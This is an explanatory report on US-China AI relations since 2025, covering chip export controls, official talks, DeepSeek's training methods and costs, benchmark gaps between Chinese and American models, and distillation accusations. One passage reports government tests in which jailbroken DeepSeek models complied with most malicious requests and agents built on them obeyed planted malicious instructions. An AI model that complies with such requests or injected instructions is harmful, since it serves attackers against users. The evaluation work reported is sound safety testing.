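# US-China relations over AI since 2025: official talks and the competition over frontier models

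## Where the two countries stood at the start of 2025

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence models, and each government treats the other as its main rival in AI. Their relations over AI involve American limits on the sale of advanced chips, Chinese limits on the sale of minerals, accusations of copying, competing plans for governing the technology, and occasional talks about its dangers. In 2025 the two governments bargained over chips and minerals but held no official dialogue on AI itself, which they began only in 2026. Many of their disputes in those two years had already taken shape by January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the White House.

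### Models and chips

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but no longer was by the end of 2024. To train such a model, developers feed text through a network of billions of numbers, called parameters, and adjust them slightly after each batch so that the network predicts text a little better. Each step uses simple arithmetic, but a vast amount of it. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours. One chip would have needed roughly 3,500 years, but Meta finished in months by running up to 16,000 chips at once.

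People in the field call this computing power "compute", and it depends on more than raw chip speed. Thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so slow links between them slow the whole system. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked right beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

Very few companies can supply any of this. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that AI developers use, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Both countries' plans therefore depend on Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington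 think tank, wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that the United States cannot downgrade its support for the island without endangering its own AI ambitions, and that a Chinese firm that buys from Nvidia is also relying on Taiwan.

### Who decides and who builds

The White House sets US policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. These require a government licence to send listed goods, software or services to certain countries or firms. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that suppliers may not sell controlled goods to without a licence. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology or equipment can also fall under American controls. BIS widened that rule in 2020 to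 cover any firm using such tools to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The Commerce Department also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as the government's largest pool of expertise in evaluating frontier models, but with no power to license a model or stop its release. The leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI) are private companies, and those that let CAISI test their models do so voluntarily.

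In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, vets chatbots before companies may offer them to the public. The Commerce Ministry negotiates on trade and runs China's own export controls, which matter because China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and weapons makers need.

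Four Chinese companies recur throughout this report. DeepSeek is a research company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, and its R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Chinese developers have favoured open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the parameters of their best models.

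### The reasoning behind the export controls

Three weeks before the first of the large chip rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2022), said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies was no longer enough. For advanced logic and memory chips, he wanted "as large of a lead as possible". In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, he described computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers", fields in which progress feeds into everything else, including military and intelligence work, and he called leadership in each a matter of national security.

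The change matters because a government that wants to stay two generations ahead can let its rival improve, provided its own industry improves as fast, while one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to stop the rival from improving at all. BIS officials tied the new rules to Sullivan's phrase at a public briefing, as the law firm Arnold & Porter noted in *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

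The formal justification was narrower. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems and abuse human rights. The rules nevertheless covered the whole country, including civilian buyers. American officials defended this breadth by pointing to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting commercial technology to military use. A rule that named only the army would achieve little if the army could use any company's data center.

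The October 2022 package restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment China might use to make them. By default, BIS would refuse any licence to supply equipment to Chinese-owned factories producing logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

The 2022 chip limit left a gap because it restricted fast chips only if they also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS scored chips on what its rules now call total processing performance, in effect trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in use. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia kept the A100's calculating speed, cut its links to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in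 China as the A800. It did much the same with the newer H100 to produce the H800, which DeepSeek used for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service. DeepSeek's early success is therefore evidence of what a badly drawn limit let through, but much weaker evidence of what a tighter one would have done.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later, announcing in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that link speed no longer counted. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is the performance score divided by the chip's area. Without the density test, a designer could have split one large forbidden chip into several small permitted ones. BIS also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters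 in China, so that they could not order through foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about half the performance limit but has fast memory.

The United States announced its next big package of export controls on 2 December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) listed new controls on high-bandwidth memory, 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and the addition of 140 organisations to the Entity List. The stated aims were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese semiconductor industry able to do without foreign suppliers. Officials still described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning tight protection for a short list of technologies. But the list was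 no longer so short, and impairing an industry is a much broader aim than keeping particular chips out of particular weapons.

American specialists disagreed about whether the export controls worked. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, told Congress in *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) that controls on chips and chipmaking tools were among the strongest instruments the United States had in its technological competition with China. Critics replied that the rules pushed China to build its own industry faster. China had adopted a policy of semiconductor leadership in 2014, years before the main controls, which weakens this objection, though losing access to Nvidia's best chips surely gave Chinese firms a new reason to buy at home. The more damaging criticisms are about how the controls were carried out. The Congressional Research Service describes rules that took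 so long to prepare that Chinese firms could stockpile ahead of them, and an Entity List that missed important companies, including the one leading China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory. The Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, agreed to align their controls with Washington's, but differences remained.

### Containment, as Beijing sees it

Chinese leaders never accepted the military explanation. In March 2023 Xi Jinping told delegates at an annual political congress that Western countries led by the United States were practising "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2023). At their summit in Woodside, California, that November, Xi told Biden that stifling China's technological progress was a way to contain its development and deprive its people of their right to develop,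 according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

Sullivan's speech and the second objective of December 2024 give this reading some support. American officials wanted to hold back a whole industry, whatever their reasons. They also had grounds for concern about military use, which are not rebutted in the Chinese complaint.

From the same facts, Beijing can argue that relying on foreign chips is dangerous because another government could cut off supplies that its economy and army depend on, which makes self-sufficiency a defence policy. Each round of American controls therefore strengthens China's case for a domestic chip industry, and each Chinese step towards one strengthens the American case for more controls. This can continue even if both governments are sincere.

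In December 2024 China responded within a day to new US semiconductor export controls, with a protest and export controls of its own. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US semiconductor export control measures* (2024) reported that the Commerce Ministry condemned the US rules as "economic coercion". On 3 December the ministry issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Gallium and germanium are used in specialised chips and optical equipment.

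### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

By the start of 2025, the two governments had met once to talk about AI. Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced systems, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American side, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Yang brought officials from the science, planning and industry ministries, the Cyberspace Administration and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

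Each government published its own account, or readout, of the talks, and the two only partly overlap. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive, and recorded American concern over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In its readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, China asked for the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and protested against American restrictions. Both governments acknowledged that AI carries risks, but they announced no agreement or joint project.

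Four people who attended gave a blunter account to the Los Angeles Times. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), they said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. The story names only one participant, an American, so this may be mostly one side's memory, but the Chinese readout supports the part about export controls. Sullivan told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He thought Xi and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, believed talks were needed but felt much less urgency than the Americans did, because Chinese policy focused more on using AI across the economy than on racing towards human-level systems. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China was so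 uninterested in the race.

A common explanation for the failure is that the wrong people met. Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the same mismatch, though their statement that the meeting focused on military uses of AI matches neither government's readout. The Asia Society, however, finds that both sides lacked technical expertise. These sources may disagree because they define "technical" differently. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, but the White House's list of participating agencies includes none whose main work is testing models.

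The meeting would probably have failed even with better delegations. China wanted relief from the export controls, but the United States would not trade it. Singer notes that in 2024 Washington rejected a "chips for safety" bargain that would have eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. China therefore had little to gain from discussing dangers it considered remote.

China's official account of Sullivan's August 2024 meeting with Wang in Beijing, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, nonetheless listed a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time". No date followed. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Trump had already won the presidential election. Sullivan recalled urging the incoming team to pick up the dialogue and finding it not particularly interested.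 The Asia Society puts more weight on the channel's structure. A few diplomats and White House staff ran it, and no agency behind it had both the expertise and the authority to carry it on, which made it easy for an uninterested administration to drop.

### Talking without governments

In official talks, participants speak for their governments and can, at least in principle, commit them to something. In unofficial dialogues, often called Track 2, the participants are scholars, former officials or company staff who do not negotiate for anyone and cannot make commitments. They can explore ideas that serving officials could not safely raise, and they usually brief their governments afterwards.

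One such series met by video in August 2024, three months after Geneva. *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024), from the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), names Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, as co-chairs of the American group. Wang Chao, a former vice foreign minister who heads CPIFA, chaired the Chinese group, which included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. The participants had no official authority, but they were well connected. Official talks on AI safety, meanwhile, entered a "two-year freeze", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter AI Safety in China.

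## DeepSeek's R1 and how far Chinese models trail American ones

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. OpenAI had introduced the first "reasoning models" of this kind four months earlier but did not release their parameters, while R1 was free for anyone to download. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, which cut the company's value by nearly $600 billion, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history.

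Investors were reacting to DeepSeek's low reported costs as much as to R1 itself. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at less than $6 million. If a strong model cost so little, American companies might not need all the chips they planned to buy. In the panic, investors confused how little DeepSeek had spent with how close it had come to the American frontier. The cost is fairly easy to reconstruct, but the gap is much harder to measure. Well-informed people have put the same Chinese model anywhere from a couple of weeks to six months behind.

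### How DeepSeek made R1

V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a "mixture-of-experts" model. An ordinary model uses every parameter to process every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, the "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. It can therefore store a great deal of knowledge while using roughly as much computation as a much smaller model. However, it needs a lot of memory, because all 671 billion parameters must remain available to the chips.

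DeepSeek first trained V3 to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It then used reinforcement learning to produce a reasoning model. In this method, a model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. DeepSeek chose problems that a computer program can mark, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or testing whether code works. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, learned from these checks and a reward for the right format, without human-written examples of reasoning.

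The scoring compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times, gets it right 4 times, and earns one point for each correct attempt. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an "advantage" of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

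R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to follow and it mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this. It first trained V3 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for sticking to one language. Next it had the model produce many answers and used the best ones, along with ordinary writing tasks, for further training. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers as well as correct ones.

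### The $5.6 million

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the calculation behind DeepSeek's well-known training-cost figure. The calculation uses GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip, in this case an Nvidia H800, running for one hour.

| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training on text (14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion) | 2,664,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 |
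| Final tuning | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the main training took about 54 days.

These numbers are plausible, though some people doubted them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a standard formula to V3's size and training text and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.8 million GPU-hours with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1, about eleven times as many. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, which is also about eleven times the 37 billion that V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The two ratios match partly by luck, since the companies used different chips and number formats, but most of the saving is about what one would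 expect from a mixture-of-experts design.

The $5.6 million is roughly what it would have cost to rent the chips for V3's final training run. It leaves out the research that settled the design, the smaller experiments, any failed runs, the salaries and the purchase of the cluster. Critics also suspected DeepSeek of training on American models' answers, which would have shifted part of the cost to those models' developers. The figure also excludes the extra training for R1, which DeepSeek put at about $294,000 in September 2025, again assuming that chips rent for $2 an hour. Some headlines reported that as the cost of the whole model, leaving out the cost of V3, on which R1 was built.

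Investors were right that DeepSeek was efficient, but wrong to conclude that a company could reach the frontier for $6 million. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as evidence that export controls cannot completely stop a country from developing near-frontier models. That is probably true, though DeepSeek got its H800s through a gap in the 2022 rules. The paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" were the problem, and that money never had been.

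### How test scores become months

A gap of eight months means the best Chinese model now does about as well as the best American model did eight months ago. Evaluators measure the gap by giving many models the same tasks, combining each model's results into one score, and finding when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score.

No single test covers everything, so CAISI (2026) combined results from several in its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It adapted item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties by finding the values that best fit the actual results. It gave equal weight to each of five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

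On the scale CAISI published, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put the gap at eight months because V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

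Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses a different set of tests and a scale that puts GPT-5 at 150. In data through December 2025, it found that every frontier model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, only about two points below xAI's Grok 4 from the same month. New models from Moonshot and DeepSeek that November and December also scored about 145, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had meanwhile reached 154.

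Epoch AI has also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This gap is closely related to the one between Chinese and American models, though not identical, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American. Epoch AI estimated it at three months in October 2025 and found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026.

Estimates of the gap in months are imprecise. Epoch AI puts the 2026 gap at both four months and 8 points, but it also reports that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months. Because the frontier moves in jumps, two reasonable ways of converting the same scores into time can disagree by several months.

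### What the American government's testers found

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek's R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1, which was released in August. It compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. Another comparison found that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's, because the cost of a task depends on how much text a model generates as well as on the price per token.

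CAISI also tested security, where the differences were larger. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they handled. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the results as "American AI dominates". His department had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison was fair in its timing, since V3.1 and GPT-5 were released two weeks apart.

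The size of the lead depended heavily on the task. In a table CAISI published that December, GPT-5 scored 90 percent and V3.1 scored 89 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the scores were 74 and 40. In the same evaluation, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

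By spring 2026 the cost comparison had reversed. CAISI could find only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that was similar to V4 Pro in both ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out in July. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI thought it was probably the best open-weight model at the time, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, a gap of four months. The scores below are CAISI's own, in percent.

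| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | 100.0 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 95.5 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 79.0 | 74.5 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 81.0 | 75.3 | 73.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78.0 | 41.7 | 43.8 |
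| CTF-Archive | Difficult hacking challenges | 70.5 | 39.3 | 32 |

The first four rows suggest that China has almost caught up, but the last two suggest a wide gap. This is partly because the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The two software tests are more revealing. The Chinese models trail by six or seven points on SWE-Bench Verified, which developers can study because it is public, but by more than 34 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. This is what one would expect if DeepSeek and Z.ai had tuned their models to the public test, but it doesn't prove that they did, because PortBench is also a different kind of task.

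### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Many Americans stopped believing they had a comfortable lead on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in website coding tests run by the evaluation company Arena. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks.

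That was too generous to K3. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 benchmarks, even though Moonshot chose which ones to publish. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and his best guess was six. Moonshot had reported all of K3's scores at maximum effort, which typically uses far more tokens than similar tests of the American models. Mowshowitz suspected that K3 did better on benchmarks than in practical work.

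Government tests a week later supported the sceptics, at least on hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 was still a real advance on GLM-5.2, which had averaged 11 steps in the network attack, and K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts.

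Moonshot improved K3 with much more reinforcement learning and announced the result, K3.1 Pro, in late October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison (2026) wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked it second, with 55 points on its index. Opus 5.5 had 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google had 53. No earlier open-weight model had come so close to the leading American model.

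By 4 December K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, after American companies released newer models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Comparing index scores over longer periods means little, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 60 points in April in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), seven more than the newer GPT-6 Astra had in October.

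The estimates for K3.1 Pro are closer together when measured in time. EconoTimes reported that it had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days. The newest official figure, from 8 December, comes from UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compared the two models on new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June, about four months before K3.1 Pro. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute now thinks that gap has broadly held.

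The best open-weight models in December 2026 are therefore Chinese, and they trail the best American models that the public can use by about three to six months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the lag could grow to as much as nine months as Chinese companies face chip controls and an American crackdown on copying.

### Reasons to distrust the estimates

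Nearly all of these figures compare release dates. Companies have their models for weeks or months before customers do, and the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released. CAISI's July tests give some indication of how much this matters, because they included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners. It scored 57 percent on the Chrome test, against 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2, so counting it nearly doubles the American lead on that test. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the effect on the overall gap depends on which country's companies hold theirs back for longer, which outsiders cannot measure well.

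Whether an estimate of the gap should include unreleased models depends on its purpose. A government worried about secret military uses, or about AI speeding up AI research, should count them, but a company choosing a model to build on should not.

Developers' own choice of tests, by contrast, makes Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. By DeepSeek's published results, V4 Pro matched American models from two months earlier. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, found a gap of eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models in coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than an older Anthropic model. American companies also choose flattering tests, but companies whose models are behind have more to gain from them.

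K3.1 Pro ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index but lower on Agent Arena, which is based on ordinary use. Agent Arena measures whether real users confirm that a task is finished, how often they complain or correct the model, and how often its commands fail. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, on the Chinese news site ITHome. Several of the models above it may be versions of one another, so the ranking probably exaggerates how far K3.1 Pro trails. Still, Agent Arena is harder to train for than a fixed exam.

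Some features of the official tests favour American models. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so they can score higher on hacking tests than the versions ordinary customers use. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out the full ability of open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

There may also be fewer official tests of the gap. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported in November that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The United States has lost its most careful public measure of the gap between Chinese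 and American models at a time when politicians are arguing about it more than ever.

### Who uses Chinese models

A less capable model can still be more widely used. A business that wants to sort customer emails, for example, only needs a model that is good enough, cheap and easy to adapt. A company can also run open-weight models on its own machines without sending data to anyone.

R1 brought Chinese models a worldwide audience. Between January and September 2025, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000 percent, by CAISI's count. But a better model does not always attract more users. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of the eight tests in CAISI's December table. Yet a month after its release, it had less than a twentieth of the downloads that gpt-oss had at the same point, and only a tenth of R1's. One reason may be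 that gpt-oss is far smaller and runs on far less hardware.

Downloads are a crude measure of use. One download may serve a million customers or never be used, and many people use open-weight models through a cloud service without downloading anything. Reliable figures for worldwide use are scarce, and nobody has a full count even for the United States. In a report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy", but that much of this use was hard to track. The committee attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and acknowledged that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance.

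Chinese models can be far cheaper than American ones. On tasks that both models always solved in UK AISI's hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost 28 cents. Moonshot, however, now sells more expensive models. K3 cost 94 cents per task in Artificial Analysis's (2026) tests, only slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3.1 Pro has the same price per token as GPT-6.1 Sol. Few customers can avoid these prices by running K3.1 Pro themselves, since even a heavily compressed copy is about 1.4 terabytes.

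The House committee regards cheap Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent. It compares them with the Huawei telecoms equipment that American carriers bought because it was affordable and later had to remove at public expense. The comparison is only partly right. Huawei could stop supplying parts and updates, whereas neither DeepSeek nor Beijing can take back a model that someone has already downloaded. But a business that builds its products around Chinese models may well want the next version, and will depend on a Chinese company to release it.

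## Accusations that Chinese labs copied American models by distillation

American companies and officials say Chinese developers build strong models so cheaply by training them on the answers of American models. This technique, called distillation, is common around the world and legal in itself. But since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and then the US government have accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale and against the American companies' terms. The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers in bulk is fairly strong, though most of it comes from the companies accusing them. It is much less clear how much the answers helped.

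### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer sends many prompts to a strong "teacher" model, discards the bad answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce the good ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

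The most valuable answers include the teacher model's written reasoning, because the student model can then learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. American companies now hide or summarise much of their models' reasoning for this reason. A teacher can also write new problems for the student or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning.

Distillation originally meant something narrower than training on another model's answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton and two Google colleagues described in 2015, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. Training minimises −Σ q(w) log p(w), where q(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and p(w) is the student's. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60 percent and "nurse" 30 percent, the student learns to do the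 same. Someone who sees only the teacher's answer, "doctor", can only train the student to minimise −log p("doctor"). Nathan Lambert, who worked on the American open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outside customers of American models cannot use the original method, because the companies do not show them the probabilities.

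AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling another company's model can break its terms of use. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training a competing system without permission. Lambert recalls that academics and small American developers used to worry about these clauses, but no company acted against them. Breaking the terms is a breach of contract rather than a crime. Fraud is a crime, however, and Anthropic says the suppliers of many of the accounts used to distil its models relied on stolen credit cards and login details.

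### What the American companies reported

In late January 2025, days after R1 shook the stock market, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but it did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek replied in September, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper with its peer reviews. The company said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although V3, like most models, had learned from web pages that included some AI-written text. The denial is plausible for R1-Zero, which learned from automatic marks for right and wrong answers, but outsiders cannot check it for every stage of training.

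Anthropic already refused to sell its Claude models in China. That same September it barred companies more than half owned by Chinese groups, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company could no longer buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore. It gave distillation as one of its reasons.

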